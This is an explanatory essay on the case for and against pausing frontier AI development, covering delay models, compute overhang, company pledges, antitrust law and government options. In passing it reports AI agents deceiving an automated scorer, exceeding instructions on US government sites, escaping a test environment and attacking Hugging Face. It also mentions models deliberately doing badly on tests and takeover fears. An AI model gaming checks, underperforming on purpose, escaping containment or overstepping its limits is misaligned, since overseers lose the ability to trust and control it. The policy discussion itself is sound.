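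In one model's main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still coming, to about 8 per cent after 20 years and about 3 per cent after 40. If half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and the damage were between one and five times what they produce, it would be best to adopt the technology in the safest industries first and take about 40 years to extend it to the rest.

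In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is best to adopt a more powerful technology even more slowly. When they raise the economy's growth rate under the new technology from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, the best time for full adoption moves from about 40 years to almost 60. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of what is at stake, so losing a few years at the start matters less than avoiding permanent harm.

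Companies would adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the industries where it could do the most damage until it has a good safety record. Either policy would restrict the use of AI rather than its development, which most proposed pauses target.

Their result depends on an assumption that favours waiting. In the model, people learn about the danger equally fast whether every industry uses the technology or none does. In practice, people learn much of what they know about a technology by using it, and a society that kept AI out of hospitals would learn little about how it fails there. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and say it might justify early experiments in a few industries. Their model is also a poor guide to extinction, because it assumes that society survives the disaster and can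 respond to it.

### Counting people who don't yet exist

Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) supports far longer delays because it counts everyone who might ever live. If humanity settled other star systems, an enormous number of people could live there, and each year of delay would reduce that number. But the stars will last for billions of years. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, starting a year late would lose a billionth of its future, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it on average. Someone who wanted as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of ten million years to make extinction one percentage point less likely.

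Such a long delay is unrealistic because humanity might destroy itself in some other way while it waited. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the falling risk from AI against this background risk, and finds that launching advanced AI with a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and advanced AI would remove it, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years, when the risk is just under 1 per cent. Counting future people nearly triples the best delay in this example, but it is still finite.

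Even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With the same starting risk and rate of research, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the chance that the launch killed everyone would fall from nearly 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

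### Facts and values in the replies to Bostrom

Some commenters thought researchers could extend lives without superintelligence, perhaps with narrower AI. Bostrom agreed that such a breakthrough would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime. Another commenter objected that a launch could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. Bostrom's calculation leaves out this possibility. The largest factual uncertainty is how quickly, if at all, research during a delay would lower the risk. Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99 per cent a year because nobody knows the real one. Two people might both count only existing lives and put the starting risk at 20 per cent. If one expected research to remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year and the other a hundredth, they would disagree by ten years about how long to wait.

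No measurement could settle whether future people should count. Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, replied that even existing people want things that a count of life-years misses, such as a good life for their children and a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, pointed out that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on slim chances of living forever. Bostrom answered that he doesn't think only existing people matter, and was exploring the implications of one view among several. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but politicians who neglect the distant future may still be horrified by the idea of humanity not having one.

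A second disagreement about values is whether a chance of killing everyone is as bad as killing the same share of people for certain. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could equally stand for the fraction of people who die at the launch. One commenter imagined killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would refuse, yet average life expectancy would rise slightly, just as it would if everyone shared a 97 per cent risk of dying together. Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only what raises life expectancy, and that a fair decision involves other considerations. Jones also treats the two cases as equal, but admits that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the risk they should accept.

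The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the calculation also leaves out the question of who may take the risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. A surgeon needs a patient's permission even when the operation is clearly worth the risk. Bostrom answers that a patient also needs to know the odds, and that his analysis could inform the decision whoever makes it. The two views are compatible, but the companies building AI have not asked for anyone's permission.

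## Could a pause make things worse?

Waiting makes sense only if it lowers the risk, and some people who accept that AI is dangerous think a pause would raise it. They made most of their arguments in the 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, when GPT-4 was new and AI agents could do very little. Events since then have weakened some of these arguments and strengthened others.

### How large would the jump be?

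If chips keep improving during a pause, an overhang of unused computing power builds up, and developers could use it all at once afterwards. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. At that rate, the first training run after a two-year pause could use 25 times as much compute as the last one before it.

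Developers would have reached that size by then anyway, so in this case the pause would gain no time. It would also deprive researchers of the chance to study a model trained on five times today's compute before anyone trained one on 25 times, because developers would go straight to the larger model after the pause.

But some of the growth in training compute can't build up during a pause. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and nobody can store training time for later. Without the growth from longer runs, the jump would be about 13 times. Most of the remaining growth comes from companies spending more, and they might not do that while they can't train anything new.

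The table shows how much larger the first run after the pause could be, depending on what kept growing in the meantime. The last column gives the delay that would remain if fivefold growth then resumed.

| What keeps growing during a two-year pause | Growth per year | First run afterwards | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar, with no extra spending | 1.49 times | 2.2 times as large | 18 months |
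| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 6 times | 10 months |
| The largest data centre | 3.3 times | 11 times | 6 months |
| Everything behind today's trend | 5 times | 25 times | None |

A two-year pause would therefore probably gain some time, but less than two years. The second row would have looked worse in 2023, when the computing power added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

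### Would chipmakers and researchers slow down too?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an online essay, argues that a pause would reduce demand for everything that goes into frontier AI. Chipmakers would invest less, fewer people would enter the field, and companies would build fewer tools for large training runs. A commenter replied that after three years a billion dollars would still buy 64 times as much compute. At the rate Epoch AI now measures, it would buy only about 3.3 times as much.

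The commenter had a better point about demand. Existing models would stay in use during a pause, and running them requires chips. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier labs, so other buyers might keep chipmakers busy. Because very large data centres take about two years to build, many of those due to open during a two-year pause are already under construction.

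Chips would accumulate even if sales stopped growing. Because sales have risen so fast, all the AI chips sold so far equal only about five quarters of sales at today's level. Eight more quarters at that level would bring the total to about 2.6 times what it is now. To prevent an overhang, a government would have to limit chip production as well as chip use, or keep some limit on training after the pause.

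Better algorithms could add to the jump, and a limit on training runs wouldn't stop people from looking for them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements used in two leading open models. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips. He counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures, and the compute used to develop new improvements has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A strict limit might therefore slow research more in future than it would have in the past.

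Improvements found in small experiments may bring little benefit until someone trains a large model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from about 8 times to 29 times when they set a harder target.

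On this evidence, algorithms would improve more slowly if training runs stopped growing. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation, that researchers developed algorithms for large models because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of algorithms. Barnett thinks strict limits could encourage methods that need less compute, which would make the limits harder to enforce.

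A large overhang could also build up unnoticed during a pause, even if progress seemed slow. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/25,000 of the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a single training run. Researchers could make a discovery like the transformer during a pause and not see its full effect until someone trained a large model again.

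### Has this happened with other technologies?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event paused progress and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record. World War II stopped progress on the record in 1939, but engineers kept improving aircraft engines. In 1963 someone put a jet engine in a car, and the record rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend.

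AI Impacts suggests that catching up after a ban is rare because governments seldom lift one completely, and because investors and skilled workers leave the field. But with so few bans fully lifted, its search had little chance of finding an example of catching up. The nuclear test moratorium, which the Soviet Union ended with a burst of explosions, may be a better example than the land speed record.

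Governments could avoid a jump by lifting the pause gradually. If they let training compute grow fivefold a year from where it had stopped, no step would be larger than before the pause, and AI would stay two years behind the old trend. Belrose, who opposed any pause in the 2023 debate, thought this would be politically difficult because participating countries would want to lift the pause as quickly as possible as countries outside it caught up.

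### Does safety research need stronger models?

Belrose also argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. Before such models existed, researchers relied on theory, and according to *Pause For Thought*, she thought some of that theory had led the field into dead ends that still confused people. Another participant, Daniel Filan, objected that Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took.

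Events have mostly supported Belrose on this point. Nobody could have learned from GPT-4 how hundreds of agents would behave if they found a way to cooperate in secret. If companies had stopped in 2023, researchers would know much less about the problems they now have to solve.

But she was too optimistic about alignment. She took companies' success at making chatbots behave as a sign that alignment was going well. Others replied that a model might say nice things to the people in charge of it while pursuing something else. OpenAI's agents did deceive an automated scorer in July 2026, although that doesn't prove they had lasting hidden goals. Stronger models have helped researchers find such problems, but the labs themselves say the problems haven't been solved.

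Researchers also have far more to study than they did in 2023. METR thinks fully explaining an incident like July's could take weeks or months. While so much about existing models remains unexplained, a lack of newer ones is unlikely to be researchers' main obstacle. Belrose's argument would become stronger again if researchers ran out of useful experiments, or if later models failed in ways that researchers can't study in today's models.

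AI agents give her side a new argument, because a stronger model could both do safety research and be its subject. A pause would then deprive researchers of some very fast assistants. How much those assistants would help is uncertain. Agents did badly at open-ended research in the Princeton test, but AI has done much better in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

Safety research often has no such check. An agent asked to make a model more honest may find a way to raise the model's score on an honesty test without making it more honest. The agents in July tried something similar. People would therefore have to check much of the work, and their speed would limit the pace of the research.

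### Should people save the pause for later?

If AI will soon be much better at safety research, it may be wise to delay a pause until then. Suppose a company or country can stop for only one year. If AI makes safety research 1.5 times as fast today, pausing now would produce as much research as 18 months of work without AI. If AI later makes it five times as fast, the same pause would produce as much as five years of work without AI.

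With these invented numbers, waiting is better on average unless the chance of missing the right moment is above 70 per cent. But this assumes that missing it would only lose the benefit of the pause. If it could also mean losing control of AI, waiting is better only when the chance of being late is much lower.

People who plan to pause later could easily act too late. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since companies introduced reasoning models in September 2024, while models without that kind of reasoning gained 6 points a year. If someone had planned a pause for when models had gained another 28 points, the slower rate would have suggested they had almost five years, but they would have had two. Companies also use new models internally before outsiders see them, and arranging a joint pause could take months.

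Companies may find it hardest to pause when safety research would be most productive. An AI system that can do most safety research can probably do most other AI research too, so a company that paused then would be giving up its fastest progress. *Pause For Thought* mentions that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised to pause when the time was right, but describes some of these promises as more believable than others.

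If a pause comes early and nothing bad happens, the public may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another one. One compromise is to agree now on test results that would trigger a pause, such as an agent hiding its activity from human investigators. That would reduce the delay once the evidence arrived, but it would work only if the tests could catch a model that was trying to pass them. The dilemma over when to pause disappears if people can pause more than once, or for as long as they need.

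### Who would keep going?

A partial pause could put the least careful developers in front. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to join, and Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to leave for places without a pause. Other governments might also increase their support for AI to try to take the lead.

Competitors are close enough to overtake the leading developers quickly if the leaders pause. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best downloadable model 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. If the leaders stopped for a year and everyone else kept up the same pace, the developer of that model would end up about half a year ahead of them. It might slow down, though, if its pace depends partly on copying methods that the leaders have already shown to work.

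If a pause lets less careful developers take the lead, the added danger depends on how much more careful the current leaders are. OpenAI was one of the leaders, yet it overlooked its agents' message board for months. If a follower is only slightly more careless, losing the lead to it adds little danger, and the delay may be worth it. If the follower does no safety testing, the pause could easily make matters worse. Developers' own descriptions of their safety work are a poor guide to how large the difference is.

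A limit on the largest training runs could also change what kind of AI people build. In the comments on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, one reader worried that researchers would turn from language models, whose written reasoning people can read, to designs that are harder to oversee. But the same reader thought companies might instead build better agents from existing models, which could be an improvement because the reasoning of ever larger models might be harder to follow.

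### Could enforcement become the danger?

The longer a pause lasts, the cheaper it becomes to break. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today. Chip performance per dollar is rising by 49 per cent a year. Barnett also cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level. If both trends continued for ten years, someone could get the same result for about $300. If only the chips improved, it would cost about $18 million.

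The enforcement a long pause would need depends on how much a training run costs. Inspectors could keep track of organisations that can spend $18 million on chips, but to prevent a $300 training run, they would have to monitor almost everybody's computer. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that algorithms wouldn't improve that fast if training runs stopped growing, but no one has tried stopping that growth.

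Belrose thought that a successful worldwide ban would require some degree of global tyranny. Matthew Barnett (not the author of the study on algorithms), who took part in the same debate, thought a long pause would either fail, releasing the overhang, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to continue. A third participant, Quintin Pope, was most worried about AI concentrating power in a few hands, and he opposed rules that would reserve AI for a few large, supposedly safer companies.

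Manheim answered that no treaty of this kind had yet led to global tyranny, and pointed to successful bans on human cloning and on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But cloning was never worth much money and industry found substitutes for the chemicals, so neither ban needed the enforcement that an AI ban might need. Alexander called the fear of a world dictatorship "silly". He argued that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them, and that even people who dislike AI would refuse to give up their laptops or gaming computers. If he is right, a very long pause is more likely to fail than to produce a police state.

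Going ahead with AI may concentrate power too, since a government or company that controlled an obedient superintelligence could have far more power than an agency that inspects data centres. How much a pause threatens freedom depends on how it is enforced. An agency that reads private files on home computers is a serious threat, but the threat is small if the agency only counts chips in large buildings and answers to a court. A pause that exempted military projects could be worse than either, because the most capable systems would belong to armed forces working in secret.

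A pause could also become permanent without any tyranny. AI Impacts points out that the people who won a temporary ban will still be around when it is due to end, while the industry that opposed them will have less money and influence. Alexander noted that California had in effect stopped people from building houses, which nobody a hundred years ago would have thought possible without a police state. The risk of a permanent pause mattered to him because he thought that without AI, humanity had more than a 50 per cent chance of dying out or seriously declining within a century, while he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. He therefore favoured short, carefully designed pauses.

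Opponents can't count both permanence and overhang as harms of the same pause. Overhang would cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities only if governments lifted the limits quickly and completely, which they would never do in a permanent pause. Opponents can fairly say, as Matthew Barnett does, that one or the other would happen.

### Which pauses survive these objections?

None of these objections rules out every kind of pause. The table shows which designs each one defeats and which it leaves standing.

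| Objection | Designs it defeats | Designs it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Overhang | A limit on training alone that ends all at once | A limit that rises in steps, or that also covers chip production |
| Safety research | A return to much weaker models | A halt at today's level in which researchers keep the best models |
| Timing | One short pause, taken too early | A pause that can last or be repeated, or one that reliable tests trigger |
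| Less careful rivals | A pause by a few companies that lasts longer than their lead | A shorter one, or one that binds every capable developer |
| Concentrated power | A long ban that requires monitoring ordinary computers | A pause of a few years that covers only large data centres |
| Permanence | A ban with no exit condition | A pause that expires unless lawmakers renew it |

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. Limiting chip production reduces the overhang but gives the enforcer power over much more of the economy. An expiry date makes a permanent ban less likely, but it may end the pause before researchers have learned enough. The design that best withstands all six objections is a pause of a few years on training in large data centres, followed by a limit that rises in steps. Existing models would stay available to researchers during the pause. It would still have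 to include every developer close to the frontier. Otherwise, it could last only about as long as the leaders' advantage, which in hacking ability is now little more than half a year.

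## Can AI companies slow down by themselves?

AI companies have already slowed down by themselves, but only briefly. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models twice in 2026, and Anthropic has put off training its next one by at least six weeks. A longer slowdown would probably require the leading companies to act together, but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement.

### The companies' game

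In this example with invented numbers, two equal companies, A and B, each choose between racing and slowing down. They compete for a market worth 100. If they make the same choice, they split it, and if only one races, it takes the whole market. Racing also raises the chance of a catastrophe, which would be a loss of 1,000 to each company's leaders, counting whatever they care about, including their own lives.

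The table gives A's expected result, which is its market share minus 1,000 times the chance of a catastrophe. B's results are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Each racing company adds 2 points of risk | Each racing company adds 8 points | One racing company creates 15 points of risk, two create 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only A races | 80 | 20 | −50 |
| Only B races | −20 | −80 | −150 |
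| Both race | 10 | −110 | −110 |

With 2 points of risk each, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows down, A gets 80 by racing and only 50 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and loses 20 by slowing down. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 10, although both would have got 50 if they had both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because either company gains 30 by breaking it.

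If racing by either company adds 8 percentage points of risk, A does better to slow down whatever B does. Geoffrey Irving described this situation when he argued that the danger had made it rational for a lab to stop alone. Slowing down becomes the better choice for A above 5 points, because racing always gains it 50 in sales and its expected loss is 1,000 times the risk it adds. Leaders who cared only about their company's money would race at almost any risk, since that money is the most they could lose in a catastrophe, while leaders who counted everyone's lives would stop at a much lower risk.

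But stopping alone is rational only if it reduces the risk. In the last column, B is nearly as dangerous alone as both companies are together, so A should race if B races and slow down if B slows down. Stopping first can still work here, because B then does better to stop too, if it can check that A has stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, checking isn't enough unless somebody also changes the rewards by more than 30, for example by fining the company that races or taking business away from it.

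Amodei thinks the market can supply some of that reward. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic, and those companies copy it. He also believes that a careful company lowers the total risk by taking part. If he is right, a careful company that stopped alone would make the world more dangerous, so even selfless leaders should carry on. But every company can believe it is more careful than the rest, even though they can't all be.

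### Promises to stop

Several companies have promised to stop training or developing models under certain conditions. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophic cyberattack or biological attack if it couldn't reduce the risk. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework that April and said it would halt development of a model with "critical" abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

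These companies judged for themselves whether they had reached the point where their policies required them to stop, and they could rewrite those policies. OpenAI's policy already let it relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if others didn't. Under its new policy, it would delay only if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone.

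OpenAI's promise was tested that summer, when the company disclosed preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 18 August). According to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), Astra was on the market by 11 September, and so many people were using it that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI may not have broken its promise, because the framework lets development continue once the company has specified safeguards. But OpenAI decided whether those safeguards were good enough, and it also had the most to gain from releasing Astra.

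### The employees' letter

The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, released on 28 July, called for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, but didn't ask anyone to use them yet. Within about a day, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the full text and a signature count from the first evening. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter.

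Because the request was only for tools, people who disagreed about using them could still sign it. Dean Ball wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee promised to fight against a permanent pause.

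Nate Soares complained that the letter was too soft. It began by saying that AI could help create a better future but that this wasn't guaranteed, although by his account experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 per cent to over 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed that much about a bridge's safety, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain self-improving machines. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought this was necessary to get so many signatures.

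The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies are worried and think the companies lack the means to slow down together. But it didn't bind any company, so one that wanted to race could endorse it without changing its plans.

### OpenAI stops training, twice

OpenAI first halted some development in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reports that by early September Altman was telling staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

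OpenAI then paused again without them. On 25 September it disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and hours later it announced that it had paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Some agents had also escaped from a secure test environment the weekend before, despite the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

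OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. It published no test that outsiders could use to tell when it had met this condition.

OpenAI stopped twice while its rivals continued, but only after its own systems had failed in public and carrying on could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. These consequences fall on the company that had the accident. They give it a reason to fix its security, but much less reason to stay stopped afterward, even if the next model is more dangerous.

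### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and keeping control of them.

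He proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and study how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
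3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, but only the second would change the companies' incentives. Amodei thought the second could go only as far as the companies' lead over China allowed.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Altman and Musk backed the essay within hours, although Musk's AI company had stayed out of earlier appeals. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of the three proposed a limit or a date. In October, Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree on one of them.

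### What the companies announced in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company's safety work wasn't good enough by then. Anthropic had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, according to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026). The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

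After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as an experiment. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

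A 14-day wait before researchers can use the newest model makes little difference at today's speed. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Suppose researchers would need 180 days to build the next model unaided, and 90 days with the newest model's help. If they worked unaided for the first 14 days, they would need 97 days in total, a week longer than if they had its help from the start. A 90-day wait would add 45 days. The real delays would be shorter, since researchers could still use the previous model.

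The wait would matter much more if AI took over most of the research. If the newest model made researchers ten times as fast, they would need only 18 days to build the next one, and a 14-day wait would increase that to about 31. However fast the models became, developers would have to wait two weeks before using each one to help build its successor. The rule is therefore better suited to preventing a sudden explosion in AI progress than to providing an extra year for safety research.

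Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all frontier companies accept limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. But they didn't propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for violations, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

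For a common measure they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had suggested the same on 22 November, when he published OpenAI's scores. The scores are logarithms, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the latest GPT-6 models below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 per cent to about 45 per cent. Small gains like this can come with new abilities. At around 0.76, the models began solving hard mathematical problems one after another, although nobody had trained them specifically for those problems. Pachocki expects further abilities that nobody can yet foresee at around 0.7.

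Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for limits. 苏 (2026) points out in *OpenAI又想叫暂停* that companies train and test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. A shared set of test texts could solve part of that problem. Training after the prediction stage is harder to account for. It can teach a model to reason much better without improving its score, so a company could stay within its perplexity limit and still build a far more capable model. And if nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a score of 0.7, it is impossible to know beforehand which safeguards a model with that score would need.

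### Do the companies mean it?

A company in the lead benefits from a rule that slows everyone equally, because the rule preserves its lead. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to go public, and asked whether an industry in that position should police itself. Rules can also protect large companies from small ones. If outside audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic could easily afford them, but a start-up might have to close. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

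David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Both companies have since accepted some delay. Anthropic began its delay before any rival had promised to match it, which is hard to explain if the company only wanted to hold others back.

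The delays were fairly cheap, though. Anthropic announced its own 11 days after its stock market debut raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that morning. A company that is short of chips, as OpenAI was in September, can also recover part of the cost of a pause by using its training chips to sell more access to its existing models. A delay long enough for a rival to overtake would be better evidence of a company's motives. Even a selfish proposal may be a good one, since the same limit could help a leading company keep its lead and give the public the extra time it wants.

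### How independent are the evaluators?

In his September essay, Amodei admitted that although Anthropic published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball called this the essay's most important admission in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), a newsletter about what companies disclose. Evaluators embedded in the company could look at what it leaves out.

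They could also make it easier for companies to slow down together. If each company fears that the others will secretly continue, as in the last column of the table, an evaluator inside every company could reassure them all. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress was inconvenient for a company trying to look cautious.

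But Anthropic chose its evaluator, METR, and gave it access voluntarily, so it can also withdraw that access. This gives METR a reason to avoid harsh criticism. Amodei compares the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors answer to the government, which can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only report what it finds.

Even legal powers may not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve found in its own review that its supervisors had noticed serious problems but hadn't pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. Evaluators at an AI company would need protected access, permission to publish without the company's approval, and someone with the power to act on what they published. A company can grant the first two by contract, but it can't credibly provide the third because it would be promising to punish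 itself.

### Would it be legal to slow down together?

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal without asking whether they had any benefits, and people harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses. A private agreement between AI companies to train smaller models, or to release them later, could closely resemble an agreement to limit output.

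Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The government had also sued the big carmakers in 1969 for agreeing not to compete in developing smog-reducing equipment. The carmakers had presented the agreement as cooperation on a public problem, but the government thought it had delayed the solution.

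On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, but competitors may reach the same view separately, and Musk and Altman were replying to a public essay. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The suit looks weak if it rests only on those public statements, but private talks about how long each company would delay its next model could make it much stronger.

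Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. The two may have different work in mind. Companies can probably share reports of escaped agents, or publish a common test for dangerous abilities, without much legal risk. Agreeing on a maximum training speed, which is what they would need to do to escape the prisoner's dilemma, would carry a far greater legal risk.

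The US Chamber of Commerce questioned antitrust experts in November, and most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could use an exemption as cover to discuss prices or shut out smaller rivals. The government could avoid that problem by setting the limit itself, because the companies would not need to agree on one.

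## What would one country have to do?

A government can order every AI company on its territory to slow down at the same time, and punish any that don't, so no company falls behind domestic rivals by obeying. The government has to limit something inspectors can check. American proposals range from rules on how companies use their chips to a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Congress has passed none of them.

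### Four ways to slow every company

In August 2026, about a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project published four options for the US government. The government would start with the simplest and move on to the harder ones, choosing either the minimum shares or the nine-month rule but not both.

| Option | What the government measures | Who checks | How a company might evade it | Where it slows AI most |
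|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause: all compute serves outside customers | Share of compute serving customers | Whistleblowers, preferably with auditors inside the company | Stockpile training data, or have a customer produce it | At the level AI has reached when the pause starts |
| Minimum shares for customers (70%) and published safety research (25%) | Shares of compute, plus capability tests | Auditors inside the company | Disguise other research as safety work, or make models do badly on tests | At lower levels of capability |
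| AI research only with models at least nine months old | Date a model finished training | Auditors who can see what people use each model for | Describe AI research as something else | At higher levels |
| Cap on risk | Estimated chance of an AI takeover | Several outside assessors | Put pressure on the assessors | Where the risk is highest, probably late |

Under the pause, any chips that a company can't use to serve customers stand idle. The easiest way around the rule is through customers, who could use the company's model to generate training data and sell it back. The project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. The project considers the pause a stopgap until the government can run something better.

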